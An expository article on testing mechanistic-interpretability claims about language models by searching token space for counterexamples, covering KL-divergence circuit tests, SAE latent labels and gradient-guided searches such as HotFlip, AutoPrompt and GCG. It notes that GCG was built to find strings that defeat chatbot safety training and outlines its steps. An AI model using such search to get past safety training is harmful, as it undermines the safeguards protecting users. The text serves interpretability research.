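# Searching token space for inputs that break a claimed language-model mechanism

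## Claimed mechanisms and what it means to break one

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside it, and nobody knows beforehand what procedure they will implement. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out this procedure by looking inside the model. For example, researchers might claim that a handful of components pick out the right name in a sentence, or that one internal signal represents ships. They base such claims on a sample of texts, but the claims also cover texts outside the sample, and an algorithm can search those texts for one on which a claim fails.

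### The parts that claims are about

A language model reads text as tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, such as whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build the vocabulary, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new unit. In an example from *Large Language Models* (2026), the pair "dc" becomes a new symbol "e", so "dcddc" becomes "ede". GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 that interpretability researchers still use, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *Småprat* (2021) lists these as 50,000 merged units, 256 bytes and one end-of-text marker.

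The model converts each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The tokens "box" and "crate" have different embeddings, and the model computes with these lists, not with the letters. Each layer computes further lists of numbers from them, called activations, and a neuron is a single position in such a list. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) describes a neuron in the open model Pythia-12B whose activation rises on phrases such as "for example".

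At the end the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. After "The box is brown. The lid is red. The box is", a competent model might give "brown" a probability of 90%.

To get there, the model has to fetch "brown" from earlier in the text, which it does with attention heads. At each position, an attention head weighs the earlier positions and copies information from the ones with the most weight. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. Each layer also has a block called an MLP, which processes each position on its own. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) explains that heads and MLPs all add their output to one running total, the residual stream, so any component can influence any later one.

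A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that is claimed to carry out a task. In one hypothetical circuit, two heads complete the box sentence. The first finds the most recent mention of the object, and the second copies the first colour word after that mention.

Other claims concern meanings, and many of them use a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second, smaller network that turns a list of activations $h$ into a much longer list $z = f(W_e h + b_e)$, in which almost every entry is zero, then rebuilds $h$ from $z$. The formula follows *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026). Each entry of $z$ is called a latent. One latent might be active on "ferry", "hull" and "captain" and get the label "ships". Another language model often writes the label. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) prompts that model with some texts that activate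 the latent and some that do not, and has it name the property that only the first group shares.

To test a circuit, researchers disable everything outside it and check whether the model's answer stays the same. Setting the other components to zero is crude, because zero is an arbitrary value that later layers may never receive in normal operation. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results that way in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Resample ablation instead replaces each outside component's output with its output on a different text, such as "The box is green. The lid is blue. The box is". The replacement no longer carries information about the brown box, but it is a value the component really produces, an advantage that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) stress in *MIB*. If the two heads produce the answer on their own, it should stay "brown", so a shift towards "green"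 means that something outside the circuit was contributing.

How much ground it gains is a matter for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities $Q$ lies from another, $P$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the full model and the circuit give the same probabilities. Suppose the full model gives "brown" 90% and "green" 10%, while the circuit gives each of them 50%. The divergence is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2$, or about 0.37. If the circuit instead gave "brown" 10% and "green" 90%, the divergence would be about 1.76.

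### The form of a claim

A claim about a circuit now has an exact form. In the notation of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, $M(x)$ stands for the full model's probabilities on a text $x$, and $C(x, \tilde{x})$ for the circuit's when all other components take their outputs from a second text $\tilde{x}$. The claim is that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x) \,\|\, C(x, \tilde{x})\big) \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x \in D \text{ and every } \tilde{x} \in \tilde{D}.$$

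$D$ is the domain, the set of texts for which the claim is supposed to hold, and $\tilde{D}$ is the set of replacement texts. The tolerance $\delta$ is the largest departure that still counts as agreement. With $\delta = 0.5$, the 0.37 above passes and the 1.76 does not. A claim about a latent has the same form but measures departure differently: for every text in the domain, the latent is active if the text concerns ships and inactive otherwise, up to some margin.

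Because the statement covers every text in the domain, a single text with a departure above $\delta$ makes it false as written. Passing texts prove it only if they exhaust the domain, which is sometimes possible. For the arithmetic task in their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues listed all pairs of one- and two-digit numbers, about 75,000 questions in total, and a researcher could run all of them. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used verification software to prove a condition of this form over infinitely many inputs, but their networks classify images, and their domains are small continuous regions around given pictures. They also report that circuits chosen by sampling lost their agreement with the model under tiny changes to the input.

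For ordinary text, researchers test a random sample, which supports a claim about most of the domain. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 independent draws are enough to give an upper bound, with 95% probability, on the 99th percentile of the departure. This bound doesn't cover the worst one percent of inputs. A sample of 10,000 random texts has a 99% chance of missing a failure that occurs on one text in a million.

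Averages are weaker still, because they can hide a large error on a single text. Ninety-nine texts with a divergence of 0.01 and one with a divergence of 10 average 0.11, well within a tolerance of 0.5. Some measures also let errors cancel. Wang and colleagues scored their circuit by subtracting its average logit difference from the model's, so a text on which the circuit is too confident can offset one on which it is not confident enough. A drop in accuracy on a task after its circuit is removed is also weak evidence. Li and Subramani knocked out circuits of heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 to 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, depending on the method used to select the components.

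Sampled evidence is still useful. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) give conditions under which a finite number of interventions can certify a claim at a stated error rate, and they certified 220 of 223 claims about language models. Their circuit claims, however, assert that some small set of heads carries the answer at a rate above a threshold such as 0.95. Such a claim is existential, since one good set of heads proves it, and it allows failures on nearly one prompt pair in twenty, while the universal claim allows none.

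A universal claim is testable only to the extent that its domain $D$ and tolerance $\delta$ are definite. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) asks for a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervention and clear criteria for success or failure, and finds that many current interpretations fall short. Researchers should also set the tolerance before the analysis. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) points out that a claim that misses a preset tolerance has failed in a specific way and cannot be quietly replaced with a weaker one. Researchers should set the domain in advance too, but they do so less often, which leads to disputes over scope when someone produces a counterexample.

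### Breaking the model and breaking the account

An input can make the model answer wrongly, or it can show that the account of the model is wrong, and the two are easy to confuse. The two invented heads illustrate the difference. According to the account, they find the last earlier mention of the object and copy the first colour word after it.

In the prompt "The box is brown. Next to the box is a red lid. The box is", the last "box" before the final one comes just before "red", so the account predicts the answer "red". That answer would be wrong, but it would be evidence for the account, because a researcher with a wrong theory of the model would have had little reason to expect that particular error.

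For the input "The box is not red but brown. The box is", the account again predicts "red", the first colour word after "box". If the model answers "brown", the model is correct and the account has failed. Resample ablation would show that the two heads on their own favour "red" while the full network favours "brown", so some component outside the circuit must be handling the "not".

Researchers studying adversarial attacks mostly look for inputs on which a model misbehaves. Breaking a claimed mechanism requires inputs on which the mechanism doesn't match the model, even though the model's answer may be good. Both kinds have been found for the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed to explain how GPT-2 small decides which of two people receives a gift. They used their account to write sentences that make the model err. An extra mention of the right name made it prefer the wrong one 23.4%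 of the time, against 0.4% when the extra mention was of the wrong name. This only partly supports their account, since some heads also attended to a word it had not covered. For the same circuit, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found ordinary sentences from the task on which the circuit's output is far from the model's.

An account can also predict the model's answers correctly and still be wrong about the mechanism. He et al. compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random seed. All six chose the right name at least 98.9% of the time, but GPT-2 small needed three heads to carry the answer, while each of the others needed two. If the two-head account were applied to GPT-2 small, a search that checked only answers would find almost no inputs that break it. The search has to measure what happens inside the model, or what the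 circuit does when the rest of the network is disabled.

### Why it takes a search

The traditional way to find out what a neuron or a latent responds to is to run a large body of text through the model and read the passages with the highest activations. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that this can be badly misleading. The paper studied BERT, a Google model from 2018, using 624,712 sentences from four collections. Neuron 221 appeared to respond to something different in each of three of them. In questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated it asked about the meaning of songs, which would suggest a neuron for song titles. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences opened with a date and reported an event, and in online novels they described people pulling things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

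Neuron 221 was typical. Annotators agreed on a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, but the patterns changed with the collection, averaging 2.5 different ones per neuron. More troubling, they agreed on a pattern in 82% of the sets for random directions in activation space. There was no reason to think these directions meaningful, yet the rate for randomly drawn sentences was only 14%. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to the annotators, BERT and the data. The annotators saw themes too readily. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the top ten in almost any direction resemble one another. Each collection covers a narrow range of language, distinct enough that a simple classifier can tell from a sentence's BERT embedding which of the four it came from.

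They advised testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) followed this advice by using The Pile, a deliberately mixed corpus, but acknowledged that a neuron that peaks in only one kind of context could still produce the illusion. Labels for SAE latents often rest on similar top-activating passages, so they carry the same risk.

A wider corpus is also limited to what people happen to have written. The Pythia neuron for "for example" responds strongly to the misspelling "exmaple", but one would have to scan a lot of text to find it. The neuron responds more strongly to "i.e. for example" than to either phrase alone. Thompson and colleagues could not find combinations like that by going through a dataset, but they found them by optimizing twelve-token prompts.

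Trying every such prompt is out of the question. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the number of twelve-token texts is

$$50{,}257^{12} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{56},$$

and a machine that tested a million of them a second would need about $8 \times 10^{42}$ years. Nearly all are gibberish, which many claims do not cover, but leaving out the gibberish helps less than one might hope. Thompson and colleagues measured how surprising real twelve-token passages are to Pythia-12B, and the average corresponds to a choice among roughly 40 equally likely tokens at each position. On that rough count there are some $1.7 \times 10^{19}$ plausible texts, or half a million years of work for the same machine. Even the texts that differ from one given prompt by a single token number 603,072, and gradient search exists largely to avoid running the model on all of them.

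## Turning a claim into a quantity to search on

A search algorithm ranks the texts it tries by a number called the objective. Claims don't include an objective, so whoever runs the search has to construct one.

In the benchmark *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025), language models try to refute incorrect solutions to problems. A counterexample must meet the claim's conditions as well as break its conclusion. For a claimed mechanism, this means the input must be in the claim's domain, but the search objective usually measures only how far the model departs from the claim. To stay inside the domain, researchers restrict what the search may change, discard texts outside the domain as it runs, or check the results afterwards.

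### Claims about circuits

For a circuit, the claim already contains a measure of departure, the KL divergence between the model's probabilities and the circuit's. The search maximizes it:

$$\max_{x \in D,\; \tilde{x} \in \tilde{D}} \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x) \,\|\, C(x, \tilde{x})\big)$$

As before, $\tilde{x}$ is the text that supplies the activations for everything outside the circuit. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired each of a thousand random texts with each of a thousand random replacement texts and looked at the largest of the million divergences, which is a crude way to maximize the divergence. A gradient method could also maximize it, because the divergence changes smoothly with the token embeddings.

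The divergence has no upper limit. When the model puts all its probability on one answer, the divergence equals $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the circuit gives that answer. This is 0.69 when $q$ is 50% and 4.6 when $q$ is 1%.

### Claims about what a feature stands for

A label such as "ships" can fail in two directions, so it needs two objectives:

$$\max_{x \in D^-} a(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{x \in D^+} a(x), \qquad \text{where } a(x) = \max_t z_i(x, t)$$

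$D^-$ contains the texts in the domain that have nothing to do with ships, and $D^+$ contains those that do. The score $a(x)$ is the highest activation that latent $i$ reaches at any token position $t$. A high score on a text in $D^-$ is a false positive, and a low score on a text in $D^+$ is a false negative. Using the maximum makes the two searches unequal, because a false positive requires high activation at only one position, while a false negative requires low activation at every position. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses this maximum to test latents that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text.

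The two directions catch different mistakes. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) distinguishes labels that are too generic, such as "animals" for a neuron active only on dogs, from labels that are too specific, such as "black cat" for a neuron active on all cats. A text about a horse exposes the "animals" label because it contains an animal but the neuron is silent. A text about a white cat exposes the "black cat" label because the neuron is active but the label doesn't fit. A search only for false positives, like the white cat text, would miss that "animals" is too generic.

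Ma and colleagues also set activation thresholds for counterexamples. A false positive must exceed half of the latent's highest activation on the original reasoning samples, and a false negative must stay below a tenth of that threshold. If the highest activation is 40, false positives lie above 20 and false negatives below 2. Activations in between count as neither, which excludes borderline cases.

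Searching for text that strongly activates a latent does not by itself test the latent's label. *ADAPT* (2026) optimizes prompts for the activation of a chosen latent to see what it responds to. For a latent labeled "ships", this search would probably return text about ships, as the label predicts. The search tests the label only if it excludes text about ships, and no formula can determine whether text is about ships. Ma and colleagues use another language model to control the content. They instruct it to write text without reasoning for one search and to paraphrase reasoning without changing its content for the other.

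Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid the judgement by assuming that the number of changed tokens tracks the change in meaning:

$$L_1 \, d_x(x, x') \;\le\; d_c(x, x') \;\le\; L_2 \, d_x(x, x')$$

Here $d_x$ counts the single-token insertions, deletions and replacements that turn $x$ into $x'$, and $d_c$ is the difference in meaning, which nobody can measure directly. $L_1$ and $L_2$ are positive constants. If this holds, replacing one token cannot change the subject of a text by much, and a large change in the latents is due to a flaw in the SAE.

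The assumption that the number of changed tokens tracks the change in meaning is convenient but weak. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review changes one token and reverses the verdict, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every token and preserve the meaning. To check whether their edits preserved meaning, Li and colleagues trained classifiers on the language model's activations to recognize a broad property of each text, such as whether a headline concerned business. After the one-token edits, these classifiers missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often. This suggests that the edits mostly preserved the broad subject of the texts, but it is weaker evidence about the narrow concepts that latents are usually labeled with.

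### Claims about what causes a behaviour

Suppose researchers claim that a certain direction in the residual stream makes a model refuse requests. The search then looks for a request that the model refuses while the direction is silent, which takes two measurements. Thompson and colleagues provide a suitable one for each, although they optimized them separately. Behaviour is the lead of a chosen token $g$, perhaps "Sorry", over its strongest rival:

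$$b(x) = \ell_g(x) - \max_{j \ne g} \ell_j(x)$$

where $\ell_j(x)$ is the logit of token $j$. The lead is positive when $g$ is the most likely next token. The reading of the direction $v$ is

$$s(x) = \left(\frac{h(x) - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^{\!\top} v$$

where $h(x)$ is the residual stream at one layer, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ normalize it.

The obvious way to combine them is to maximize $b(x) - s(x)$, and it works badly. A text with a lead of 9 and a reading of 5 scores 4. A text with a lead of 1 and a reading of 0 scores only 1, although it is the one on which the model refuses and the direction is silent. A better objective gives no credit for excess:

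$$\max_{x \in D} \; \Big[ \min\big(b(x), \beta\big) - \lambda \max\big(0,\, s(x) - s_0\big) \Big]$$

$\beta$ is the lead that counts as a refusal, $s_0$ is the highest reading that counts as silence, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second condition. With $\beta = 1$, $s_0 = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, the two texts score $-4$ and 1, so the score ranks them correctly.

A hit refutes the claim that the model refuses only through this direction. It does not refute the weaker claim that the direction is one of several routes to refusal. To test whether the direction is sufficient for refusal, one would instead search for texts that produce a strong reading but no refusal.

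### What the search may change

The widest option is to let the search choose every token. Thompson and colleagues start from twelve random tokens and allow any of them to change. This works well for testing a claim about how a latent behaves on any text, but poorly for a claim about a circuit for one task, because almost every string of twelve tokens lies outside the task.

A search over a template covers only inputs that fit the template. For the circuit that handles gifts between two people, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso filled in the names, place and object of a fixed sentence from lists. Every combination is a proper instance of the task, but the list of objects had only eight entries, including a kiss, a bone and a computer, so searching it could not reveal a failure that occurs only with other objects.

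In *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), the search can rewrite one whole sentence of a story while the rest stays fixed. In one story, a man called Max tries a new mountain trail, and the last sentence breaks off just before the word that describes him when he reached the summit. The search had to make "injured" more likely than "triumphant" by rewriting a sentence in the middle. It changed "He checked the weather forecast and packed extra water" to "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear", which is close to what a person might have written.

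Li and colleagues allow the least freedom, changing only one token of a real text. For a text of $n$ tokens, they make $n + 1$ separate attempts, each replacing the token at one position or adding one at the end. The original text is the comparison, so any change in the latents must come from the replaced or added token. They report the average over all attempts. Averaging is too cautious for refuting a claim, because success at one position would be enough.

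The search can also use a short list of tokens and insert several at once. Ma and colleagues take the three tokens on which a latent is most active in a body of reasoning text, then add them to ordinary text at the start, throughout, or in place of random words. They also insert pairs and triples of tokens, and tokens together with the words that usually precede them. This search is very narrow, but when it finds a false positive, the inserted tokens explain why the latent activated.

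The search has to exclude some tokens. When Thompson and colleagues looked for prompts that Pythia-12B would continue with "dog", their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), often repeated "dog" in the prompt, so they made it reject any prompt containing the letters d-o-g in sequence, in upper or lower case. It then found prompts containing "canine" and others beginning with "animaux", French for "animals".

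Banning a string can miss other ways of expressing the same concept and can also exclude unrelated words. Forbidding "ship" in a search for false positives would still allow "ferry" and "trawler", and would needlessly exclude "friendship". In the search on refusals, a ban on "sorry" would stop the prompt "Repeat the word Sorry", but not a prompt that asks for the usual English word of apology. Bans easily remove the most obvious cheats, but a person or another model still has to read the remaining inputs.

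### When the gradient is zero

Many methods use the gradient of the objective to guess which token replacements are worth trying. The gradient lists how fast the objective changes as each number in the input changes. It exists only if the objective is differentiable with respect to the tokens, which Thompson and colleagues state as a requirement for EPO, and it helps only if it isn't zero.

Many quantities of interest fail here. Li and colleagues compare two texts by the overlap between their most active latents:

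$$\frac{|\mathcal{I}_k(z_1) \cap \mathcal{I}_k(z_2)|}{k}$$

where $\mathcal{I}_k(z)$ is the set of the $k$ most active latents in $z$. With $k = 4$, the overlap can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A slight change in the activations normally leaves both sets as they were, so the slope is zero. When a set does change, the overlap jumps.

A single latent can have the same problem. Take a toy latent that reads one token, whose embedding consists of two numbers:

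$$f = \max(0,\; e_1 + e_2 - 1)$$

At $e = (0, 0)$, the sum inside the brackets is $-1$, so $f = 0$. Raising $e_1$ to 0.01 brings the sum to $-0.99$, and $f$ is still 0. The gradient of $f$ is therefore $(0, 0)$, which can't be used to rank tokens. But the value before the cut-off, $u = e_1 + e_2 - 1$, has the gradient $(1, 1)$, so it rises when either number rises. We can use this gradient to rank some possible replacements.

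| Embedding of the replacement | Change in $u$ predicted by its gradient | New $u$ | New $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.4) | +1.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| (0.2, 0.3) | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (−0.5, 0.4) | −0.1 | −1.1 | 0 |

The predictions are exact here because $u$ is linear. In a real model, many layers lie between the embedding and the latent, so the gradient gives only a rough estimate.

The search uses the smooth stand-in $u$ to propose tokens and the true measure $f$ to choose among them. Li and colleagues similarly shortlist tokens with the gradient of the cosine similarity between two lists of latent values before the cut-off. They then compute the real overlap for a batch of texts made with these tokens, and replace the current text only if the best text in the batch scores better. If the search also used the stand-in to make the final choice, it could settle on a text that resembles its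 target in thousands of values below the cut-off but shares few of its active latents.

The true measure can also be too coarse to register partial progress. Suppose the token with embedding (0.9, 0.4) did not exist. Moving to (0.2, 0.3) would be progress, but $f$ would still be 0, so a search that accepts only improvements in $f$ would reject the step. Li and colleagues faced this problem when they tried to switch single latents on or off, so they replaced the yes-or-no measure with the latent's rank among all latents. In one of their examples, changing "Write" to "look" at the start of a request moved a latent from 17,812th place to 22nd. Rank also suits SAEs that keep only the $k$ strongest latents, where a latent can be off simply because others are stronger.

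Some flat regions do not hinder the search. The capped objective for refusals also becomes flat, but only once the model refuses and the direction is inactive, when there is nothing left to improve.

### High scores that mean little

A search can satisfy its objective and still find nothing of interest. In another story from ContextBench, a politician proposes a healthcare plan and economists judge it to be either "rash" or "sound". The search had to fill in an open sentence so that the model would favour "rash", and it produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." This sentence evokes the skin condition, so the result is not evidence of how the model evaluates hasty policies.

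Graham and colleagues inspect such outputs by hand because a shortcut can be informative. If the claim had been that a latent represents recklessness, and the latent had activated on the sentence about shingles, the same trick would have produced a genuine false positive.

A less obvious weakness of the KL divergence is that it can be high even when the circuit and the model agree on the most likely answer. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also tested a circuit in GPT-2 small for completing a span of years. After "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", any two-digit number above 94 makes sense. This sentence gave their highest divergence for the circuit, 5.31, when the replacement text was "The voyage lasted from the year 1601 to 16". The model and the circuit both ranked 95 as the most likely ending, and the circuit's next choices, 99 and 97, were also valid. The researchers explain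 the high divergence by noting that a start in 1694 permits five endings and a start in 1601 permits 98, so the two texts call for very different probabilities.

A small calculation shows how this distorts a search. Assume that the model spreads its probability evenly over the permitted endings, and that components outside the circuit pull the circuit's probabilities halfway towards those for 1601. For a start in 1694, the model gives each permitted ending $1/5$, while the circuit gives it $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac15 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac1{98} \approx 0.105$. The divergence is $\ln(0.2/0.105)$, about 0.64. A start in 1620 permits 79 endings, and the same calculation gives a divergence of 0.10. The circuit is equally incomplete in both cases, but with a tolerance of 0.5 only the start in 1694 is a counterexample. A search on this objective will favour starts in the nineties for almost any circuit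 that is incomplete in this way, and will reveal little about what is wrong with this one. One remedy is to also require that the circuit's most likely answer differ from the model's, which would have eliminated all ten of the worst pairs for this circuit.

But the permitted endings can't be the whole explanation. If the probabilities were evenly spread, even a circuit that copied the answer for 1601 would score only $\ln(98/5)$, about 2.98. Stronger evidence comes from a second run of the same circuit, in which uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso always gave the replacement text the same event and century as the original. The replacement year still ended in 01. Over a million pairs, the average divergence was 0.08 and the highest 0.60. In the main run, where any text could supply the replacement activations for any other, the average was 2.09 and the highest 5.31.

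Searching $\tilde{x}$ as well as $x$ makes the test much harsher. If the replacement text shares the original's event and century, the components outside the circuit keep that information and can still contribute to the output, whereas an unrelated replacement text removes it. Searching both texts also enlarges the search space to about $7 \times 10^{112}$ pairs, given GPT-2's vocabulary and twelve free tokens in each text.

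Whether the harsher test is fair depends on the claim. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that the published account of the gift circuit gives no role to the place or the object, so changing them in the replacement text should not matter. For that circuit, the argument is good. But the researchers who found these circuits used the restricted pairs. Because $\tilde{D}$ is part of the claim, just as $D$ is, failures on other pairs do not refute a claim of agreement only on restricted ones.

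Hadad and colleagues define the two demands separately for image networks. One definition fixes the replacement activations and requires agreement on every input in a region. The other fixes the inputs and requires agreement for every set of replacement activations that some input in the region can produce. They can also verify both demands together. The restriction to activations that an input can produce also matters in a search over text. Optimizing the replacement activations directly, as lists of numbers, would be easier than looking for a text $\tilde{x}$ that yields them. But the search might then find activations that no text produces, and the objection to setting components to zero would apply again.

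## Gradient-guided token replacement: HotFlip, AutoPrompt and GCG

Outside toy examples, the gradient is only a guide to which tokens to try. The methods that use it this way come from research on adversarial attacks, which moved between 2017 and 2023 from changing single letters in news stories to composing whole strings of tokens. These methods minimize a loss $L$, so a search for inputs that raise an activation or a divergence uses the negative of that quantity as $L$.

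### Scoring every replacement with one backward pass

Hold every token of a text fixed except the one at position $r$. The loss then depends only on the embedding at that position, which is currently $e_a$, the embedding of token $a$. If token $b$ takes its place, a Taylor expansion gives the new loss:

$$L(e_b) = L(e_a) + (e_b - e_a)^\top g_r + \tfrac12 (e_b - e_a)^\top H_r\, (e_b - e_a) + \dots$$

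Here $g_r$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $r$. The matrix $H_r$ holds the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes as the embedding moves. Dropping everything after the gradient term leaves the first-order approximation:

$$L(e_b) - L(e_a) \approx (e_b - e_a)^\top g_r$$

The right-hand side takes little compute. A forward pass runs the model on the text and gives the loss. A backward pass then applies the chain rule from the loss back to the input and gives $g_r$ for every position at once. Scoring a replacement then takes a dot product, without running the model again. With a twelve-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary, one forward and one backward pass are enough to score all 603,072 single-token replacements. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) notes that the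 dot products with the whole vocabulary take less compute than one forward pass in every model studied there.

Some papers write the same step with one-hot vectors. A one-hot vector has a 1 for the current token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the embedding matrix $E$ picks out the token's embedding, so the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector is $E g_r$. Entry $b$ of that gradient minus entry $a$ equals $(e_b - e_a)^\top g_r$. The $e_a$ term is the same for every candidate token at a given position, so a search can ignore it when comparing tokens at one position but has to keep it when comparing replacements at different positions.

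The approximation is accurate only near $e_a$. Gradient descent handles this by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one, but a token search can't take small steps because the vocabulary is a fixed set of points, and the replacement token may be far from $e_a$.

Suppose that an embedding consists of two numbers, the current token lies at $(0, 0)$, and the loss is

$$L(e) = -(e_1 + e_2) + e_1^2$$

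The gradient is $(-1 + 2e_1,\, -1)$, which equals $(-1, -1)$ at the current token. Two replacements are available:

| Embedding of the replacement | Change in loss predicted by the gradient | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | −2 | +2 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | −1 |

By the gradient estimate, the first replacement should lower the loss twice as much as the second, but it raises the loss, and only the second lowers it. The error comes from the term $e_1^2$, which adds 4 for the first replacement and nothing for the second. As $e_1$ grows, the loss falls to −0.25 at $e_1 = 0.5$, then returns to 0 at $e_1 = 1$ and keeps rising. No token lies at $(0.5, 0)$, so the search can't stop at the low point, but it can run the model on both replacements and keep the one that lowers the loss.

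### From HotFlip to AutoPrompt

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), the first method in this line, attacked a news-topic classifier and did not test a claimed mechanism. The classifier reads stories character by character, so each character acts as a token. In a story about the 100th birthday of Soweto, a township in South Africa, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's prediction from "World", with 57% probability, to "Sci/Tech", with 95%.

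HotFlip picks the change with the largest predicted effect across all positions and characters. To make several changes, it uses a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partly edited texts and extends each of them. It computes a new gradient after every change and ranks the texts by the sum of the predicted effects so far. Five changes with a beam of ten texts take about 50 forward and 50 backward passes. For a 100-character text and a 70-character alphabet, the same search would take about 350,000 forward passes if it computed the exact loss of every change.

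HotFlip ranks edits by prediction alone, so it would choose $(2, 0)$ in the example above. But the predictions were good enough for character edits. The beam search fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the stories when it could change up to a tenth of the characters, even when a success required the classifier to be at least 90% confident in the wrong topic.

Replacing words was harder for Ebrahimi and colleagues, since changing a word often changes what the text means. They allowed a replacement only if its embedding was close to the original's and it was the same part of speech, and they did not replace common function words. Under these rules, one or two replacements could change the classifier's prediction on only 41 film reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. That low figure is mostly due to the rules, so it isn't much evidence about how well the gradient identifies effective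 replacements.

Wallace and colleagues made two changes that later methods kept. First, they averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs to find a short string of tokens that has the same effect on any input it precedes. For an interpretability claim, the equivalent would be a phrase that switches on the "ships" latent at the start of any text about something else. Second, they checked the gradient's predictions by running the model. Working from left to right, they tried the tokens with the best predicted effect at each position and kept the strings with the lowest actual loss on the batch.

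*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi et al., 2020) used gradient-guided token replacement to study models instead of attacking them. To find out what BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, had learned in pretraining, it turned tasks into fill-in-the-blank questions. For film reviews, the model saw the review, a few tokens the search could change, and a blank. The search chose tokens that made the model fill the blank with a word for the right verdict. The best string for RoBERTa was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With it, RoBERTa judged 91.4% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% using the researchers' own wording, "this movie was".

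Each step of AutoPrompt tests replacements at one position. It uses the gradient to shortlist the $k$ tokens with the best predicted effect there, with $k$ set to 10 or 100 in the film-review search. It then runs the model once with each shortlisted token and keeps the best one. In the example, a shortlist containing both replacements would lead to $(0, 1)$. A step takes about one forward and one backward pass to make the shortlist, plus $k$ forward passes to test it.

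To avoid choosing tokens that suit only a few examples, Shin and colleagues shortlisted candidates on one batch of data, tested them on another, and picked the final prompt on a third set. They still describe the search as sometimes brittle, because it greedily takes the best single change at every step. *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) describes an implementation that picks the position at random and rejects any token that fails to lower the loss. This keeps the prompt from getting worse but makes the search more likely to get stuck.

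Shin and colleagues treat a prompt's performance as a lower bound on what a model knows. On two datasets about paraphrase and entailment, neither the prompts their search found nor their handwritten ones did much better than chance, but they did not conclude that BERT lacked the knowledge. Similarly, failing to find a counterexample by search does not show that none exists.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

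Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) to find strings that defeat a chatbot's safety training. Nothing in the algorithm depends on that goal. To look for a false positive of the "ships" latent, one can use the loss

$$L(x) = -\max_t\, u_i(x, t)$$

where $u_i(x, t)$ is the latent's value before the cut-off at token position $t$. With the original settings, the search then runs as follows:

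1. Fill 20 positions with any tokens, for example exclamation marks.
2. Run the model and the SAE forward and then backward, which gives the gradient $g_r$ at each of the 20 positions.
3. At each position, score the whole vocabulary with the first-order approximation and list the 256 tokens with the lowest predicted loss. Leave out banned tokens such as "ship" and "ferry".
4. Make 512 copies of the text. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's list.
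5. Run the model on all 512 copies and compute their actual losses.
6. Continue from the copy with the lowest loss. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until the search has made 500 steps.

The ban in step 3 is the only addition to the original. The content of the final text still needs the usual check, and the latent must actually be active on that text.

A single step takes one forward and one backward pass for the gradient and 512 forward passes for the tests. According to Zou and colleagues, the tests take by far the most computation. A full run tests 256,000 texts, a very small share of the possible ones. The lists in step 3 contain 5,120 replacements, so each step tests at most a tenth of them. With a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, just over a million texts differ from a given 20-token text by a single token, and each step tests about one in 2,000 of those.

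In step 6, GCG as published takes the best of the 512 copies even if the current text was better, so the loss can rise from one iteration to the next. This lets the search leave a text that no available replacement improves, but whoever runs it should store the best text so far, because the last one may be worse.

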